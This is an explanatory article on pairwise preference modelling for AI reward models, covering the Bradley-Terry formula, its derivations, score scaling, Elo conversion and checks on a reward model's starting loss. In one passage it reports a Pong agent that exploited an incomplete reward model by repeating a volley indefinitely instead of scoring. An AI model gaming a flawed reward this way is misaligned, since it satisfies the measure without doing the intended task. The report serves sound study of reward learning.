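# Preference modelling with pairwise comparisons: how a score gap becomes the probability that one answer is preferred

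## What a preference model is and what it is built from

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a judge will prefer. It gives each option a numerical score and turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the judge will prefer one option to the other. Psychologists have used such models to measure attitudes, and chess federations use a similar model to rate players. When preference models are used to train AI assistants, the options are two answers to the same request, and the score is meant to track how good an answer is.

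A preference model is built from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a judge preferred. The preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judge may be a person or another AI model. In a typical pair from the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer. "Chosen" means only better than the other answer. Both answers can be wrong, as Lambert (2026) points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a model can still learn from the label.

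Suppose a trained model scores three answers to the question of why the sky is blue, giving A 1.8, B 0.8 and C -0.2. The score gap between A and B is 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0. The gap between B and C is also 1.0, and the gap between A and C is 2.0. With a gap of zero, the model would predict that a judge is equally likely to prefer either answer. The wider the gap, the higher the predicted probability that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring answer. C's negative score only places it below A and B and does not mean it is a bad answer.

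### Why judges compare answers instead of grading them

Comparing two answers requires much less of a shared standard among judges than grading each answer out of ten, because the judge sees both answers at once. A grade depends on the judge's own standard, so one judge may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. The same judge may also grade more harshly after reading twenty good answers than after reading twenty poor ones.

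In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgements of short video clips. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem with text. In early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

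Both of these reports come from working experience, and the controlled evidence is more mixed. Christiano and colleagues removed human inconsistency from a test by having a program supply either the true total reward of a clip or a comparison based on it. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true rewards, probably because those rewards varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. So learning from comparisons seems to sacrifice little even when the alternative is perfect grades, which people do not give.

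Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who could not write an ideal reply, as the older method of training on human-written answers requires, can often tell which of two replies is better. They add that for qualities such as tone or creativity, there is no single correct reply to write.

Judges still often disagree. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ziegler and colleagues, picking the best of four texts, agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This disagreement is a good reason for the model to predict a probability and not simply a winner. It is also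 useful because a label doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was, so the size of a score gap has to come from how consistently judges prefer one kind of answer to another across many pairs.

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 and notes that many teams new to the work use AI judges instead. Some subjects, such as mathematics, don't need a human or AI judge, because a program can pair a correct solution to a problem with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as chosen.

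### From a text to a single number

Scoring answers requires some grasp of language, so engineers start from an existing language model. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Normally, a final layer converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model of this kind, usually called a reward model, engineers replace that final layer with a much smaller one.

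The replacement is a linear head. It holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results. Write h(x, y) for the hidden state at the last token of prompt x followed by answer y, and w for the list of weights. The score is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Liu and colleagues list 4,096 numbers in the hidden state of LLaMA 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, so the head adds less than a millionth to the model's size. The language model therefore does nearly all of the computation that distinguishes a clear explanation from a muddled one, and training adjusts its weights along with the head's.

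The score is computed from the hidden state at the last token because only that state can draw on the whole prompt and the whole answer. These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the head random initial weights in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

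The model scores each answer separately. To get the three scores in the example, an engineer runs it once for each answer, on the prompt plus that answer, so the text of B does not affect A's score of 1.8. During training, the two scores of a pair are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, which depends on the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

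Scoring each answer separately saves a lot of computing. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but the model needs only nine runs, one per answer. However, a single number per answer cannot capture some patterns of preference that a judge reading both answers together could register. The scorer can also be much smaller than the assistant it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for an assistant of 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

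Preference modelling is one part of a larger procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Builders start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect preference pairs, fit the scorer to them, and then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to produce answers that score well. Training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the policy's starting version. The scorer replaces the human judge during policy training because people could not judge answers fast enough. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, each with a newly written text to score, but had collected only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks. Builders can then collect new pairs from the improved policy and repeat the process.

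### From handwriting samples to chatbots

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to build a scale from comparisons. He considered people judging weights, shades of grey and the excellence of handwriting. He placed the specimens along a psychological continuum and assumed that a person's reaction to each could vary from one occasion to the next. How often people rank one specimen above another then measures how far apart the two are on the continuum.

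Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a simpler rule for rating the players in a tournament. Each player has a strength, and the chance of winning a game is proportional to it, so a player with three times an opponent's strength wins three games in four. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the rule in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts, and it is now named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce set out axioms for choosing among any number of options. Only one model satisfies them, according to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), and with two options it is the Bradley-Terry model.

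Christiano and colleagues applied the rule to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They compared their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward after training on 700 human comparisons per task. One simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

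Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues got a convincing result in summarisation, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. In their 6.7-billion-parameter models, about a third of the advantage over imitation came from writing longer summaries. InstructGPT followed in 2022 and covered a much broader range of requests. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

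This scorer is still the standard one. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common type and says it accounts for most preference tuning. An exact share is hard to give because the companies behind the leading assistants do not publish their full training recipes. Besides feedback training, the training that follows a language model's initial training now includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

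### Answers that judges compare only once

Older uses of these models relied on items that were compared many times. Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, wrote that the law ideally applies to a single observer who judges every possible pair several hundred times. Similarly, a chess rating summarises a player's results over many games. Public chatbot leaderboards also compare the same items repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot. With that much data, a statistician can estimate a separate score for each one.

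Individual answers are compared too rarely to estimate a separate score for each one. An answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N unrelated scores from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 answers, that is about 1.15 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors, but only 50,000 are available. Similarly, if every player in a chess federation had played one game, half would have won and half would have lost, and there would be no way to tell one winner from another. Even a perfect table of scores for old answers would be of little use in training a policy, because the policy writes new ones.

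So the score has to be predicted from the text, which is how answer A can have a score of 1.8 although no judge has compared it with anything. Sports analysts similarly rate a new team by its line-up and funding before it has played a match. By 1973, statisticians had extended the Bradley-Terry model in this direction by making the score a weighted sum of known features of each item. A reward model also uses a weighted sum, with the hidden state as its features. One label can then affect the scores of many answers. If a judge prefers a clear explanation to a muddled one, the resulting change in the weights will tend to raise the scores of other clear explanations too.

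Rankings reduce the problem a little. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer is compared with the eight others. But one person makes all these comparisons in one sitting, and Ouyang and colleagues found them so correlated that a model fitted to them as if they were independent overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got better results by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

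Sun and colleagues proved that when a neural network predicts preferences from features of the text, its probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true probabilities are smooth enough and training comes close to the best available fit. Their proof assumes these features are fixed, but most reward models keep changing theirs during training, so I read it as support for the general approach more than as a guarantee for any particular model.

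The evidence suggests that reward models generalize better to new labelers than to new kinds of answer. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on, which is close to how often the labelers agreed with one another. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on clips from the start of the player's training, it captured just part of what made for good play. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

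## Turning a score gap into a probability

The Bradley-Terry model turns a pair of scores into a probability with one short formula, which textbooks write in two ways. The older way uses strengths. Each answer i has a strength p_i, which must be greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

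This assumes that the judge always picks one of the two, so ties need an extra term.

A reward model's scores can be negative, as C's -0.2 is, so they cannot serve as strengths directly. Lambert converts a score r_i into a strength by setting p_i = e^(r_i), where e is about 2.718. An exponential is positive whatever the score. The formula becomes

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i). The top becomes 1. The bottom becomes 1 + e^(r_j) / e^(r_i), which equals 1 + e^(-(r_i - r_j)). So

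P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_i - r_j))) = sigmoid(r_i - r_j).

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores.

In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 1.8, 0.8 and -0.2, which correspond to strengths of 6.050, 2.226 and 0.819. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is 6.050 / (6.050 + 2.226) = 0.731. Applying the sigmoid to the score gap, sigmoid(1.0), gives the same number. The probability that the judge prefers B to C is also 0.731, because that gap is also 1.0. The gap between A and C is 2.0, so the probability that the judge prefers A to C is 0.881.

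| Score gap | Odds that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |

Reversing the sign of the gap gives the complementary probability, so the probability that B is preferred to A is 1 - 0.731 = 0.269. The curve is steepest at zero, where an extra 0.1 of gap adds about 2.5 percentage points. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, while increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about one.

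The odds follow a simpler pattern than the probabilities. For a probability p, the odds are p / (1 - p). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they equal the ratio of the two strengths, p_i / p_j, which is e raised to the score gap, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. Adding two score gaps therefore multiplies the corresponding odds. If the odds are 2.718 for A over B and 2.718 for B over C, the odds for A over C are 2.718 × 2.718 = 7.389. The probability that A is preferred to C is then 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881.

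This rule lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, fitted the formula to 372 judgements from a taste test of four versions of one product. Four versions make six pairs, but the tasters never compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted strengths of those two, 0.229 and 0.143, give a probability of 62% that a taster would prefer version 3. To make such predictions, the model has to restrict the probabilities for the other pairs. The Bradley-Terry model has three free numbers, while a table with a separate probability for each of the six pairs would have six. Bradley found no sign that the restriction hurt the fit on the five pairs with data, though not all preferences satisfy it.

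### Choosing in proportion to strength

Many other curves rise from 0 to 1, so the sigmoid needs a justification. Duncan Luce justified it by considering choices among more than two options. Under his choice axiom, removing some options does not change the relative odds of the rest. Suppose a judge choosing the best of A, B and C picks A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. If C is removed, A's probability under the axiom becomes 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731.

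Luce considered people who choose in stages, first narrowing a menu to a shortlist and then picking from it. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, he accepted that the intermediate steps could affect the result of a complicated choice, but argued that in a simple choice the probability of ending up with a given option should not depend on which shortlist the person drew up.

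The formula follows in two steps. Write P_T(i) for the probability of choosing i from the full menu T. For a smaller menu S, the axiom gives

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every k in S).

We then define the strength p_i as P_T(i) multiplied by any positive constant. The constant cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probability of choosing i is its strength divided by the total strength on the menu. With only i and j on the menu, this is p_i / (p_i + p_j).

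The axiom is less plausible when two options are nearly the same. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, repeats the economist Daniel McFadden's example of a traveller choosing between a car and a red bus. Under the axiom, adding an otherwise identical blue bus lowers the predicted probability of driving, although nobody who prefers driving has a reason to switch.

Preference pairs avoid that difficulty, but if every menu has exactly two options, there is no smaller menu to compare it with. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that the axiom then places no restriction on the choice probabilities. For data made up only of pairs, we therefore have to assume from the start that odds multiply.

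It is enough on its own. Pick any answer as a benchmark, and define the score of every other answer as its log-odds of beating the benchmark. If odds multiply, log-odds add, so

log-odds(i over benchmark) = log-odds(i over j) + log-odds(j over benchmark).

Moving the last term to the left gives log-odds(i over j) = r_i - r_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With C as the benchmark, the scores are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for C. Each score differs from the original by 0.2, and the gaps are unchanged.

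The mathematician Thomas Jech gave a reason in 1983 to expect odds to multiply. When judges cannot compare A with C directly but can compare each with B, he counts a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C. He counts a win for C if both results are reversed, and ignores mixed results. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, the probability of a win for A is 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534, and the probability of a win for C is 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.072. Before rounding, their ratio is 7.389, the product of the separate odds. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* describes as "a little bold". The argument depends on treating mixed results as uninformative, which a critic could reject.

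### Adding random error to each score

The other derivation starts from a single judge looking at two answers. Following Thurstone, suppose the judge's impression of answer i is its score plus a random error, r_i + ε_i, and that the judge prefers whichever answer makes the better impression. The judge then prefers i to j when

ε_j - ε_i < r_i - r_j.

For a given score gap, the probability that one answer is preferred depends on the distribution of the errors. It is a sigmoid function of the gap if the errors are independent and each has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that such an error is below x is exp(-e^(-x)), and its density at x is e^(-x) exp(-e^(-x)).

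Write d for the score gap r_i - r_j. If the error on answer i happens to be x, the judge prefers i when the error on j is below x + d. Averaging over all values of x gives

P(i over j) = ∫ e^(-x) exp(-e^(-x)) exp(-e^(-(x + d))) dx,

with x running from minus infinity to infinity. The two exponents combine into -e^(-x) (1 + e^(-d)). Substituting u = e^(-x) turns the integral into

∫ exp(-u (1 + e^(-d))) du,

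with u running from 0 to infinity, and this equals 1 / (1 + e^(-d)), the sigmoid of the gap. In other words, the difference between two such Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, more than the gap of 1.0 between A and B, so it is not surprising that a judge would prefer B more than a quarter of the time.

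One rationale for assuming Gumbel errors comes from the statisticians Thompson and Singh, who suggested in 1967 that an impression results from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, its error will be close to normal. If it depends only on the strongest stimulus, the error will have a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimuli. A judge who reacts to the most striking thing in each answer would then behave roughly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, while one who averages over everything in the answer would depart from it slightly. This rationale is not evidence of how people read answers. Comparisons alone could not confirm it, because the difference between two errors has exactly the same logistic distribution if both follow the mirror image of a Gumbel distribution, with the long tail on the left.

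Sun and colleagues apply this argument to people labelling AI answers, but they assume the randomness comes only from drawing an annotator at random from a population. They suppose that each annotator has fixed biases and would always give the same label to the same pair. Under this assumption, 0.731 means that 73.1% of annotators prefer A to B. But the same formula also fits a population of identical annotators who each pick A 73.1% of the time. An engineer with only one label per pair cannot tell which of the two explanations is correct.

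With one Gumbel error per answer, the error differences between A and B, B and C, and A and C are all logistic. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, and it can be logistic because those two are not independent: both include the error on B. The sum of two independent logistic variables would not be logistic.

### What the formula fixes and what it leaves free

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, because the constant cancels in each gap. A, B and C could score 11.8, 10.8 and 9.8, for example, and the probabilities would be the same as before. Adding a constant to the scores multiplies every strength by the same factor. Bradley fixed that factor by requiring the strengths to sum to 1. In the example, the strengths are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are also the probabilities of choosing each answer when all three are offered.

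A score of 1.8 therefore has no meaning on its own. The value sigmoid(1.8) = 0.858 is the probability that a judge would prefer A to an answer to the same question with a score of 0, not the probability that A is good. The position of 0 is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every score would change the result for A to 0.99999. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a system which needs the probability that a single answer is correct, for instance to decide whether to block it, has to learn a separate conversion from scores to probabilities.

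The constant may also differ from one prompt to the next. It still cancels if it depends only on the prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model does not measure quality on an absolute scale. If A scores 1.8 for explaining why the sky is blue and an answer about tax law scores 2.5, the formula gives no reason to think the tax answer is better.

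In practice, the scores of trained reward models carry some information across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, pooled them across 378 prompts, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. For six reward models, the answers kept had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This left every gap within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest drop was in a model trained on preference pairs, whose loss does not directly train it to get the overall level of a prompt's scores right.

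A likely explanation is that the same weights score every prompt, so a prompt whose answers are all clear will tend to have high scores throughout. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training produces this only as a by-product, and engineers who need to compare answers across prompts can do better by training for that comparison directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model to match each prompt's average rating as well as the rating differences between its answers. The answers this model selected had ratings 0.18 points higher than those selected by a model with ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

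Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the probabilities. Doubling A, B and C to 3.6, 1.6 and -0.4 keeps them in the same order, but the probability that A is preferred to B rises from 0.731 to 0.881, and the probability that A is preferred to C rises from 0.881 to 0.982. Someone who only wants the best of several answers can ignore this change, but it matters for predicting how often judges will agree with the choice.

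The unit of the scores comes from the size of the random errors. If the errors were s times as large, the formula would be

P(i over j) = sigmoid((r_i - r_j) / s),

and doubling both the scores and s would leave every probability as it was. Comparisons reveal only the ratio of the gap to the errors. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Decision-Aid Methodologies* (2016) makes the same point about travel choices: no amount of data can identify the variance of the errors, so the analyst has to fix it by convention. The Bradley-Terry convention, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows by deriving the model from a more general one, is a logistic difference with s = 1.

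A score gap therefore measures the difference in quality between two answers relative to how much the judges disagree. Suppose careful experts and hurried crowdworkers judge the same two answers, and 88% of the experts but only 73% of the crowdworkers prefer the first. A model fitted to the experts' judgements would put the answers about 2 apart, one fitted to the crowdworkers' would put them about 1 apart, and both gaps would be correct.

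### Thurstone's normal curve

Thurstone himself assumed normal errors. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, which gives

P(i over j) = Φ((r_i - r_j) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s sets the unit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the sigmoid a link function, meaning any increasing curve that turns a score gap into a probability and gives complementary results when the two answers swap places. Other assumptions about the errors produce other links. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists Φ beside the sigmoid, along with two links that have heavier tails than the normal curve.

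With s = 1.702, the normal curve stays within one percentage point of the sigmoid at every gap.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry (sigmoid) | Thurstone (normal, s = 1.702) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9983 |

The difference between the two models is close to its largest at a gap of 1, but even there it would take roughly 9,000 judgements of pairs with exactly that gap for the difference to reach two standard errors. This fits Bradley's report that the two models give very similar results in applications, for which Bradley cites a comparison on tests of typewriter carbon paper.

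The curves diverge in the tails. At a gap of 5, the lower-scoring answer has a chance of about 1 in 150 under the sigmoid and about 1 in 600 under the normal curve. At a gap of 8, the chances are about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 770,000. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by 2.718 under the sigmoid, and by a growing factor under the normal curve. If a judge clicks the wrong button on a lopsided pair, the result is therefore much less probable under Thurstone's model than under Bradley and Terry's. Real labels contain some careless mistakes, which modestly favours the sigmoid, although at large enough gaps a fixed rate of wrong clicks would exceed what either curve allows.

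Convenience is a stronger reason to choose the sigmoid, which has a short formula and gaps that are log-odds, while Φ has to be computed numerically. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* opens with its lead author being asked at a conference why he had not used Thurstone's model, and being unable to say much more than this. The paper then collects about two dozen derivations. In one, p_i / (p_i + p_j) is the simplest formula, counting arithmetic operations, that gives equal strengths an even chance and approaches 0 or 1 at the extremes. Another assumes that a competitor's total number of wins contains all the information in the results about its strength. The derivations show that many reasonable assumptions lead to the same formula, but not that human judges satisfy any of those assumptions.

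### Converting a score gap into chess ratings

People who compare AI models often report Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. Where the sigmoid uses powers of e, the Elo formula uses powers of 10 and divides the rating difference D by 400:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400)).

The two formulas agree when 10^(D/400) equals e raised to the score gap. Taking logarithms gives D = (400 / ln 10) × gap, or about 174 points for each unit of gap. A 100-point lead corresponds to a gap of 0.576 and gives a 64% chance of winning, while a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

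In the example, A leads B by 174 points and C by 347. The ratings are as arbitrary as the scores. Setting C at 1,000 would put B at 1,174 and A at 1,347. Setting C at 1,500 instead would raise all three ratings by 500 without changing the predictions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early report on an assistant from Anthropic, uses this conversion to make human judgements and reward-model scores comparable. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies at each turn, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. To avoid confusion, they used "Elo" for what the crowdworkers preferred and "scores" for what the reward model predicted. Their printed formula for the win rate has 10^(D/400) without the minus sign, so D has to be the opponent's rating minus the model's own.

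When each model has a single rating, a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate over the mix of prompts used to compute the ratings. The win rate on one kind of prompt can be very different. For example, a model that wins nearly every comparison on programming and loses nearly every one on poetry can have the same rating as its opponent.

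## Checking the start: how a scorer that knows nothing behaves

A new reward model's output layer is filled with random numbers, so its scores should predict a judge's choices about as well as a coin toss. The resulting loss is easy to calculate in advance. If the first loss of a training run is far from that figure, something is probably wrong with the code or the data, and an engineer can find out before continuing the run.

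For one preference pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Taking the score gap as chosen minus rejected,

loss = -log sigmoid(gap).

Some papers write this as log(1 + e^(-gap)), which Lambert shows is the same quantity.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
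| -2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

In the running example, A leads C by 2.0. The loss is 0.127 if the judge prefers A and 2.127 if the judge prefers C. The difference between the two losses always equals the gap, which here is 2. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the loss by only 0.109 when the model is right, but raises it by 1.891 when the model is wrong.

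### Two scorers with no information

The simplest scorer that knows nothing gives every answer the same score. Every gap is then zero, every predicted probability is 0.5, and the loss is -log(0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.693. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, gives this figure for its reward model. The loss is the same for every pair, so it does not depend on the labels or the size of the dataset, and every later loss can be compared with it. A model with a loss of 0.60 on new pairs has learned something about the judges' preferences, while one with a loss of 0.75 does worse than giving every answer the same score.

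Andrej Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends a similar check for any classifier. With n classes, the loss should start at -log(1/n). The guide also advises adjusting the output layer when one class is much more common than another, but a reward model doesn't need this because a constant added to both scores cancels in the gap. Another check is to train a copy of the model with its inputs set to zero, to see how well it does without any information. For a reward model, we already know the result, because identical inputs get identical scores and the loss is ln 2.

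Another uninformed scorer outputs a gap of +4 or -4 at random, regardless of the answers. Half its losses are 0.018 and half are 4.018, so its average loss is 2.018, nearly three times that of the constant scorer, although it has no less information. Both scorers give the chosen answer the same average probability, because (0.982 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.5. They illustrate Lambert's warning that maximising the average probability of the judges' choices is not the same as maximising the average log-probability.

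The confident guesser does worse because the loss curve is convex: it bends upwards, so the average of its heights at -4 and +4 is higher than its height at the midpoint, zero. The same result follows from the probabilities. If a guesser gives the chosen answer probability p half the time and 1 - p the other half, its average loss is -½ log(p(1 - p)). The product p(1 - p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the average loss is lowest there.

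For small gaps, a simple approximation shows how much random scores cost. Near zero,

loss ≈ ln 2 - gap/2 + gap²/8.

If the gaps are unrelated to the labels, positive and negative gaps balance and the middle term averages to zero. For gaps with standard deviation s, the average loss is then about ln 2 + s²/8.

| Standard deviation of random gaps | ln 2 + s²/8 | Average loss if the gaps are normally distributed |
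|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 1.193 | 1.068 |
| 10 | 13.19 | 4.05 |

The approximation is good for s up to about 1 but useless by s = 10, where the loss grows in proportion to s rather than s².

Training therefore tends to remove random confidence. *ENCORE* (2025) describes a reward model that uses learned weights to combine ratings on several safety rules. It proves that a rule ends up with almost no weight if its ratings are random with respect to the labels. The proof assumes that the weight starts near zero, but the approximation above suggests the same result without that assumption, because multiplying a random rating by a weight w adds about w²s²/8 to the loss, which is smallest when w is zero.

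### Reading the first loss

A real reward model starts between these two scorers. Its head has random weights, as in the two reward models of *CRISP* (2026), so it gives slightly different scores to different answers, and the first loss is usually a little above 0.693. How far above depends on the size of the weights.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They drew the head's initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state vector. If the numbers in that vector are about 1 in size, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 1. For pairs of answers with unrelated hidden states, the score gaps would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the average loss would be about 0.90. Answers to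 the same prompt probably have fairly similar hidden states, which would bring the loss closer to 0.69.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that the original paper gave the spread as 1/(d + 1), omitting the square root that its code included. Training can start well with either version, though with 2,048 numbers in the hidden state, leaving out the square root would make the gaps 45 times smaller and the first loss 0.693.

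A first loss of 4 is too high for a scorer that knows nothing. It would mean random score gaps of around 10, probably because the output layer is badly scaled. Training can often recover, but its first steps go towards undoing unfounded confidence. A high first loss can also come from code that adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, which is worth checking before changing the layer. Oprea and Bâra (2026) write the loss as a sum in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, and for a batch of 32 pairs the sum for a constant scorer is 22.2.

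A first loss slightly below 0.693 can happen by chance. The same random weights score every pair, so if they happen to give higher scores to longer answers, and the judges also prefer longer answers, the loss starts slightly lower. Chance is unlikely to explain a first loss of 0.5. The engineer may have loaded an already trained model, or the input may reveal the label. For instance, the chosen answers might all end with an end-of-text marker that the rejected ones lack. A random head is unlikely to use such a leak immediately, so a leak more often shows up as a loss that falls sharply in the first few dozen steps.

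The first loss reported in a training log may not be the starting loss. The trainer documented in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* reports the average loss over an interval, by default ten steps, so the first figure includes steps taken after the model has begun to learn. An optional term that keeps scores centred near zero also adds to the reported loss. The cleanest check is to compute the pairwise loss alone, on a fixed set of pairs, before the first training step.

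The starting loss should be measured on a large set of pairs. With random gaps of standard deviation 1, the loss on individual pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average over a batch of 64 has a standard error of about 0.06. The average score can't be used for this check, because its level is arbitrary. When Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds, its mean score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across the seeds, while its accuracy varied by 0.3 percentage points.

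### When the loss stays at 0.69

If the loss starts at 0.69 and stays there, the model is learning nothing useful. *Training Metrics*, a guide to direct preference optimisation that uses the same baseline, lists too low a learning rate and data problems as the likely causes.

Truncating the text can produce a loss of exactly ln 2. *OR Else* cuts each prompt and answer to 512 tokens in total. With a limit like this, a prompt that fills all 512 tokens leaves no room for either answer, so the model receives two identical inputs and training cannot separate their scores. Hugging Face's trainer avoids this by discarding any pair with a text over the limit. A similar bug occurs if the code reads the score at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the answer, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for both answers.

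Another possibility is that part of the model is not training. Engineers often save memory by freezing a language model's weights and training a small set of added ones. Hugging Face warns that they must then explicitly set the new score head to train as well, or it may keep its random weights. The added weights might still learn to work with a random head, so this mistake can slow learning without stopping it.

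To tell bugs from difficult data, Karpathy's guide suggests training on a handful of examples, as few as two, until the loss is close to zero. A reward model should be able to memorise two preference pairs by widening their score gaps. If it can't, the fault is probably in the code or the settings. If it can, but the loss on the full dataset stays at 0.69, the labels may be close to random, or the model may be too weak to detect what the judges are responding to.

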